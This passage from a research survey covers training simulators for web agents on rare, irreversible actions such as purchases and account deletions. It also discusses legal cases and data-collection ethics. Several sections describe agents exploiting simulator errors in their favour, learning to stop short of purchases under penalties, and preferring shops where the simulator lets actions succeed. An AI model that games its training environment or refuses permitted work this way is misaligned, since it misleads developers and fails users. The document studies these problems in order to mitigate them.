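Whether researchers may do this work depends partly on how they connect to the site. The leading American case concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026, a federal judge barred the assistant from Amazon's customer accounts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court held that the customer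 accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is a tool. In September, the court rejected Amazon's request to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The ruling depends on how Comet works. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the browser runs on the customer's computer, and the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions without ever contacting Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises companies not to connect their own systems directly to the websites their tools use. A laboratory that runs a crawler or places test orders from its own machines makes this kind of connection. Volunteers who record purchases in their own browsers are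 closer to Comet's customers, so the ruling probably helps them more than it helps the laboratory.

Volunteers might still break a site's rules. The court noted that Amazon can regulate its users through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves.

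Amazon has since relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, for breaking its Conditions of Use, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

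*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 a judge had cut some of Amazon's amended claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. An earlier report, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026), matters more for data collection because the judge indicated at a November hearing that a claim about the activity of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. A laboratory whose staff buy and cancel things to record the results could face a similar claim, although no ruling in this case concerns training data.

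The safest course is to read each site's terms, ask permission, identify the project and stop if the owner asks. This would shrink the sample and exclude Amazon unless the company agreed. Opening accounts under invented names breaks many sites' terms.

### Sellers, other customers and personal data

A live order also affects people who never agreed to take part. A small seller may pack a parcel before the cancellation arrives, lose a card fee, or have its last copy of a book reserved for an hour. Researchers can limit this harm by ordering items with plenty of stock, cancelling within minutes, and placing no more than a few orders per shop. They should not reserve scarce things such as medical appointments, concert seats or hotel rooms, because another customer may go without. They also should not post reviews, which would mislead readers. Data on these actions should come only from sandboxes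 or from people who want the result for themselves.

Website owners bear costs even when no order goes through. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* notes that Amazon spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet, including staff time on tools to block it. A handful of visits to each of two hundred shops would create far less work for their owners, but a project that disguised its traffic could prompt the same kind of response.

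Checkout and account pages contain names, addresses, order histories and parts of card numbers, and sometimes a gift recipient's details. Wang, Lu and colleagues masked such details with an automatic program before any person saw the recordings, and then checked the results by hand. For checkout recordings, the masking program should replace each name, address and order number with an invented one instead of blanking it out. It should use the same replacement throughout the recording, because a simulator has to learn that the address on the payment page reappears on the confirmation.

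Volunteers should also be able to review and delete a recording before it leaves their computer. A recorder that collects more data than its users expect can lead to a lawsuit. Kim (2026), in *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*, describes a proposed class action alleging that Comet collected users' browsing histories even after they had opted out. No court had ruled on these allegations when Kim reported them.

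### Correcting a replica with a small sample

A thousand live recordings is a small training set for a simulator, but they can show what a replica gets wrong. The researcher performs the same action on the real shop and its replica, using the same kind of account, and compares the next page, the emails and the pages several days later. One live recording is enough to expose some errors. If Harrow Lane Books refuses to close an account with a parcel in transit and its replica closes it, a programmer can add the missing rule the same day. The corrected replica can then produce hundreds of recordings of that refusal, with different customers and page designs.

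The sample can also correct replicas of shops that nobody visited. Suppose that 200 live account closures and the matching replicas give these invented results:

| What happens after "Delete account" | Real shops | Replicas before correction |
|---|---|---|
| The account closes at once | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) |
| The shop emails a link to confirm | 50 (25%) | 16 (8%) |
| The customer must contact staff | 30 (15%) | 4 (2%) |

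Someone who then builds 1,000 replicas can give 600 of them the first rule, 250 the second and 150 the third. The margin of error for a share p estimated from n shops is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the first rule, with p = 0.6 and n = 200, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, which is small enough to show that the uncorrected figure of 90% was badly wrong. The calculation assumes that the 200 shops are a random sample of those the replicas are meant to represent. If only small shops gave permission, the corrected replicas will behave like small shops.

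Some rates can't be estimated from the paid workers' orders. If none of 200 small orders leads to a fraud check, the earlier formula for empty samples gives an upper limit of about 1.5%, but that limit applies only to small orders by careful workers with valid cards. A shop probably checks a $900 order to a new address far more often. Volunteers' recordings or the owner's counts would give a better estimate of how often banks and fraud checks stop real customers.

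The researchers should also keep some shops out of the correction. If they repair the replicas using 150 shops, they can check whether the repaired rules also fit the other 50. They could also use the 250 recordings from those 50 shops to test a simulator against the pages that real sites returned after purchases and deletions. None of the tests in the earlier sections does this.

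## Training on few examples and signalling what the simulator does not know

A thousand live recordings would have almost no influence on a simulator if a developer just added them to a log of a million transitions. The developer can give each recording more weight during training, or supply the missing knowledge as program code or retrieved help pages. When an outcome is unknown, the simulator can report that instead of generating a made-up page.

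### Giving rare examples more weight

Suppose that a log of a million transitions contains 500 destructive ones. They make up 0.05% of the log, so ordinary training largely ignores them. A weighted loss changes this:

$$L_w(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\log P_\theta(s'_i\mid x_i,a_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For transition i, x_i is everything the simulator receives before the action, a_i is the action, and s′_i is the recorded next page. Ordinary transitions have a weight w_i of 1 and destructive ones a larger weight w. To give n destructive transitions in a log of N a share f of the total weight, the developer sets

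$$w=\frac{f\,(N-n)}{(1-f)\,n}=\frac{0.01\times 999{,}500}{0.99\times 500}\approx 20$$

Each destructive transition then counts as much as 20 ordinary ones, and together they make up 1% of the total weight. Raising their share to 10% would require a weight of 222 per destructive transition. Both figures assume pages of equal length. Training sums the loss over tokens, so if confirmation pages are half as long as the average page, a 1% share requires a weight of about 40.

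Oversampling means showing the simulator each rare example about 20 times per pass through the log. On average, this has the same effect as weighting, but training runs more smoothly. Simulators learn from batches, small groups of examples processed together. With batches of 64, a destructive transition would appear in about 3% of batches under weighting, and would count 20 times as much as an ordinary example. Under oversampling, nearly half of the batches would contain one, and it would count the same as any other example.

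The developer can also train in two stages, first on the whole log and then briefly on the destructive transitions mixed with ordinary ones. Without the ordinary ones, the simulator could lose some of what it learned in the first stage. Repeating the second stage when new recordings arrive takes little compute. Gu and colleagues gave Dreamer-7B a second stage of training on sandbox data, but did not select for destructive actions.

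None of the simulator developers discussed so far reports weighting destructive transitions more heavily, so the risks have to be inferred from the method. One risk is memorisation. If the 500 examples come from five shops, the simulator may learn those shops' wording and rules and apply them to every other shop. Five examples from each of a hundred shops would be safer, and the developer should stop training when predictions for shops outside the training set get worse.

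Another risk is a simulator that predicts disaster too often. Whether weighting causes this depends on what the weight is attached to. If every "Place order" click gets a weight of 20, whatever the result, the proportions of accepted and refused orders stay the same. But suppose that the developer gives the extra weight only to refusals, in a shop that accepts 80% of orders. The simulator would then learn a refusal rate of

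$$\frac{20\times 0.2}{20\times 0.2+1\times 0.8}\approx 83\%$$

The same arithmetic can correct a log with the wrong proportions. Under the sandbox plan, Harrow Lane Books, the invented shop from earlier sections, accepts only 20% of recorded orders. Multiplying the weight of accepted orders by 4 (0.8/0.2) and that of refused orders by 0.25 (0.2/0.8) restores the real rates of 80% accepted and 20% refused.

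Even when the proportions are correct, a simulator may apply what it learned about "Delete account" to "Delete draft" or "Remove from cart". The second stage should therefore include clicks on harmless buttons with similar names.

### What WebWorld's small-data results show

Two experiments with WebWorld by Xiao and colleagues suggest that a small set of examples can be enough. In one, they trained models on reasoning examples, in which a written explanation comes before the predicted page. They compared an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model with one that had already been trained on WebWorld's full log. They averaged the scores for factual accuracy and realism to get a total score.

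| Reasoning examples | Ordinary language model | After training on the full log |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.535 |
| 1,000 | 0.403 | 0.561 |
| 2,000 | 0.430 | 0.537 |
| 10,000 | 0.510 | 0.552 |

The model trained on the full log did better after 1,000 reasoning examples than the ordinary model did after 10,000. Most of that advantage must come from the million items in the log, since the ordinary model scored only 0.403 after training on the same 1,000 examples. The comparison leaves out the log-trained model without any reasoning examples, so we can't tell how much those examples added. The scores in the last column fall and then rise again, which looks more like noise than support for Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that too many reasoning examples can lower performance.

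The other experiment trained both models on examples from outside the web: programming interfaces, coding, games and desktop programs. After 1,500 examples, WebWorld averaged 0.400 and the ordinary model 0.176. After 3,000, the scores were 0.463 and 0.298. Both models saw the same new examples, so the gap reflects WebWorld's head start. WebWorld did best on desktop programs (0.705 after 1,500 examples), which are the most similar to web pages.

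These results make it plausible that a simulator with broad training can learn a new format or a new kind of environment from a thousand or so examples. They provide little evidence about rare outcomes. The reasoning examples came from the same log and added explanations but no new actions. The examples from other domains mostly showed usual outcomes, whereas a shop simulator has to learn when the usual outcome doesn't happen.

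*MLE-World* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a simulator that predicts the results of machine-learning experiments without running them. It keeps failed runs in the training data because a simulator trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, the ones users most need it to catch. For a simulated shop, the equivalent would be to keep every declined card payment in the training data.

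### Keeping the rules in code

A simulator need not learn that an order empties the cart if a program does the emptying. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, use that name for a system in which ordinary web code holds the state of the world and a language model writes the text. Each step happens in a fixed order:

$$z_{t+1}=f_{\text{code}}(z_t,a_t),\qquad y_{t+1}\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid z_{t+1})$$

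Here z is the data that the program holds, f_code is the rule that updates it after action a, and y is the text that the language model π_θ writes from the updated data. The program computes each change to the data, and the language model cannot affect it. In the earlier design with marked events, a language model proposed each change to the database and a program checked it.

Suppose a customer of Harrow Lane Books tries to pay for a $25 book with $18.40 of store credit. The program rejects the payment, leaves the balance unchanged and records the reason, and the language model writes a page explaining the rejection. If the customer opens "My orders" five steps later, the program supplies the list, so the book can't appear there by mistake. The language model could still misstate the balance as $19.40, so the program should insert amounts and order numbers itself. Feng and colleagues have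 the model fill in a fixed set of fields, which guarantees the right format but not the right values.

They calculate a random seed from a place's location, so the model produces the same text on each visit without storing it. In a shop, a page such as "My orders" has to change after a purchase, so its seed would have to depend on the stored data as well as the address.

Someone still has to write the rules, and may not know them. In *AI Alchemy*, a demonstration game by Feng and colleagues, a language model fills in missing rules. When two materials touch for the first time, the model proposes a reaction within set limits, and the program stores it as a permanent rule. A shop simulated this way would behave consistently, but a wrong guess would become permanent too. If the model guessed that Harrow Lane Books closes accounts while a parcel is on its way, the simulated shop would do so for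 every customer.

The demonstrations also include a travel atlas and a card game, but no shop. Feng and colleagues describe how the demonstrations behave but do not measure their accuracy. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests language models as simulators, offers a general argument for the design. It attributes simulators' failures to a tension between models that generate text and environments that follow fixed logic. Its tests cover written rules, and it notes that environments with unstated rules need separate checks.

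In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements of what stored state can do. Their system, Trace2Env, turns recordings into a reference of observed transitions, rules and data fields, without training a model. A language model uses this reference to propose the next page and the changes to the stored state, and a program checks the changes before saving them. The researchers tested Trace2Env on two text games by letting an agent complete tasks inside the simulator and then replaying its actions in the real game.

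| Game and simulator | Success inside the simulator | Success of the same actions in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks), language model alone | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld (science tasks), language model alone | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

The agent succeeded in 93% of ALFWorld tasks and 85% of SciWorld tasks when it played the real games directly. In one failure, the agent used a "put" command that ALFWorld doesn't support. The language model alone predicted that the object had moved, and every later page was consistent with that mistake. Trace2Env predicted that nothing happened, and the agent found the right command. An unsupported command resembles a refused payment because a simulator has to predict that the action failed. But these games have few hidden rules, and Trace2Env had recordings of them to learn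 from.

### Looking up the rules

Many shops publish the rules that a simulator lacks. If Harrow Lane Books states on a help page that it won't close an account while a parcel is in transit, a simulator that reads the page at prediction time might get the refusal right, even if its training data contained no refusals.

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that retrieves such texts. They collected over 30,000 passages from sources such as WikiHow, GitLab's documentation and Adobe Commerce's administration guides. For each task, a language model rewrites the request as a clear question, a search finds similar passages, and the language model ranks them. The simulator reads the top five before it predicts the result of each candidate action. Retrieval took about five seconds per task, less than 2% of the total time.

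Three language models wrote plans for 40 tasks, and one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared all the plans, including its own, with official instructions. Retrieval raised the share of plans that matched from 50–65% to 85–95%. The models scored higher on single steps than on plans written without retrieval, picking the true next page over a similar one 77% to 86% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% on this test but did little better than guessing in Chae and colleagues' similar one, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

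The gains for agents were smaller. On WebArena, R-WoM raised success rates by 1.8 to 4.0 percentage points over the best alternative. Mei and colleagues tested it on the 113 task templates for which instructions existed, all on GitLab and the store's administration pages, so the results don't cover customers checking out. The passages mainly explain how to do something, whereas a refund policy states what happens afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested whether a simulator uses such policies correctly.

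A help page can supply a rule but not the facts that determine whether it applies. For example, the simulator may retrieve the rule that a parcel in transit blocks account closure but have no record of whether this customer is expecting one. R-WoM's instructions have the simulator rely on its own knowledge when no passage fits, so the agent receives the same kind of confident prediction with or without supporting evidence.

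Developers can also retrieve recorded transitions and give them to the simulator. Long and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the five most relevant steps from past recordings, and its average prediction score across seven environments rose from 69.5 to 73.8 out of 100. In a simulated online shop with recordings of only three successful sessions, the score rose from 77.3 to 86.1. The 500 destructive transitions could therefore be useful without any training, and a developer could add new ones immediately.

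The simulator could copy another customer's details from the items it retrieves, so Trace2Env labels each item as supporting, uncertain or useful only for its format. A confirmation page from another shop would be labelled useful only for its format, because its layout may be a good guide but its order number and refund rule are not.

### Penalties for the unknown in offline reinforcement learning

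Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from a fixed log, without letting it act in the real environment. Researchers in that field ran into the same problem years before web simulators existed. An agent that practises in a learned simulator tends to find situations where the simulator is wrong in the agent's favour, usually ones the log doesn't cover.

Two methods from 2020 became standard references. MOPO lowers the reward wherever the simulator is uncertain:

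$$\tilde r(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)-\lambda\,u(x,a)$$

r̂ is the reward that the simulator predicts for action a in situation x, u measures the simulator's uncertainty, usually using several separately trained simulators, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In MOReL, the agent instead moves to a final state called HALT and receives a fixed penalty if the simulators disagree by more than a set amount.

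*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes a reproduction of MOPO's penalty with a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the agent earned more reward inside the learned simulator but entered more uncertain situations. A stronger penalty lowered both, and the simulator's estimate of the agent's performance came closer to the agent's performance under the reference dynamics. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It subtracts an uncertainty term when choosing among several answers to a question, so that an unfamiliar answer with a high score doesn't win automatically. It doesn't cover simulated web pages.

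### Detecting a gap in a web simulator

Disagreement between simulators is harder to measure when they predict web pages than when they predict robot positions. Two simulators may list different recommended books and still both predict that the order went through. A developer should therefore sort the predictions into outcomes, such as accepted, refused or waiting for approval, and compare those.

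The developer also has to separate chance from ignorance. Suppose five simulators each predict an 80% chance that an order will be accepted. Their predictions agree, and the remaining 20% reflects facts that the page doesn't show. If they instead predict 99%, 60%, 95%, 66% and 80%, the average is the same, but the simulators clearly haven't learned the rate. Only the spread between their predictions should count as a gap.

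Simulators can also agree on a wrong prediction. If all five started from the same language model and trained on the same log, they may all predict the standard notice that an account has closed. Using differently trained models would help, but their training data probably includes many of the same help articles.

Another signal is distance from the data, which measures how much the current page and action differ from the nearest recorded ones. A distance calculated on the whole text would miss the most important case, where the page is familiar but the action was never recorded. For example, a log from collectors that stop before paying contains thousands of checkout pages but no clicks on the "Pay now" button. The score therefore has to compare the action separately. A simple version would count how often each kind of action appears in the log and flag those below some minimum, which applies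 the coverage argument at prediction time.

The simulator can also signal its own uncertainty. *MLE-World* takes a confidence score from the first token its simulator writes and gets a real result when that score is too low. A web simulator could similarly begin each prediction with one word for the outcome ("accepted", "refused" or "unknown") and then write the page. The probabilities for that first word would show the simulator's confidence without any extra predictions. A developer could easily make "unknown" examples by labelling pages where "Place order" is visible but no collector ever clicked it.

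How often the simulator chooses "unknown" depends on how training rewards it. Suppose that a correct outcome earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and "unknown" earns r. A simulator whose best guess has probability p of being right should make that guess only if

$$p>\frac{r+c}{1+c}$$

With r = 0.5 and no cost for errors, the simulator guesses whenever p is above 50%, so it would call every order in the invented checkout accepted. With c = 3, the threshold rises to 87.5%, and it would call every order unknown, even if it knew the rates exactly. *UCPO* (2026), a training method for language models that answer questions, finds that a fixed reward for uncertain answers can make a model either overconfident or evasive, so it adjusts the reward as the model improves. For payments, rewarding accurate probabilities would probably work better, with "unknown" kept for cases where the simulator has no basis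 for estimating them.

### What an agent should do at a gap

Declining to predict works well when an agent is only looking ahead, because the agent can then ask the user or leave the last click to them. Current systems don't always allow for this. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores each simulated result as failure (0), partial success (0.5) or success (1), with no score for an unknown result. If the scores are low, the agent tries to propose a better action, but after a set number of rounds it carries out the best-scoring one anyway. The agent completed 24.5% of 233 tasks on VisualWebArena, 1.8 percentage points more than the best alternative. For a payment, it would be safer to stop when the rounds run out.

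A check before an irreversible step can help if the simulator predicts that step well. In WebShop, Li and colleagues let agents buy only after a simulator trained on many purchases predicted success. This raised the success rate of every agent they tested, although allowing more checks didn't always raise it further.

Declining to predict an outcome seriously limits what an agent can practise. If the simulated shop stops at "Place order", the agent never sees a confirmation, a declined card or a refund. A penalty for reaching the unknown outcome makes this worse. If the agent loses 1 point for reaching it and nothing for leaving the book in the cart, it will learn to stop at the cart, even though the real shop would accept 80% of its orders. This agent would be safe, but it would fail every task that requires a purchase.

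A developer with a sandbox can replace some of the predictions with real results. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, did this for agents that run experiments. A language model predicted the score of each experiment, and the researchers ran about 10% of the groups of attempts for real. They compared the predicted and real scores to correct the other predictions, and gave the real results more weight when the predictions were poor. Training ran three to four times faster and matched or exceeded training on real results alone. They proved that, without correction, a consistent error in the predictions leaves a gap in performance that more training doesn't close.

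The correction would help less with a checkout. If a simulator predicts success for both good and declined cards, comparing its predictions with sandbox results can show that only 80% are right, but not which ones. All the simulated orders would get the same corrected score, so the agent would have to learn how to handle declined cards from the real attempts alone.

Where no sandbox exists, a developer can have the simulator produce several plausible results instead of one. For "Delete account", an agent could practise with an immediate closure, a confirmation email and a refusal. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a simulator for seven kinds of environment including the web, lets developers deliberately vary results in this way. Its developers say that such changes prepare agents for unusual cases and produced better agents than training in real environments alone, but the comparison did not test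 payments or deletions.

The invented results have to stay labelled as invented, because the developer doesn't know how often each one occurs in real shops. But the agent can learn habits that are useful in any shop, such as opening "My orders" after paying or trying to sign in after closing an account. The developer would need to reward the agent for reporting the result correctly, including when the result is a refusal. Otherwise the agent may learn to prefer shops where the simulator lets the action succeed.
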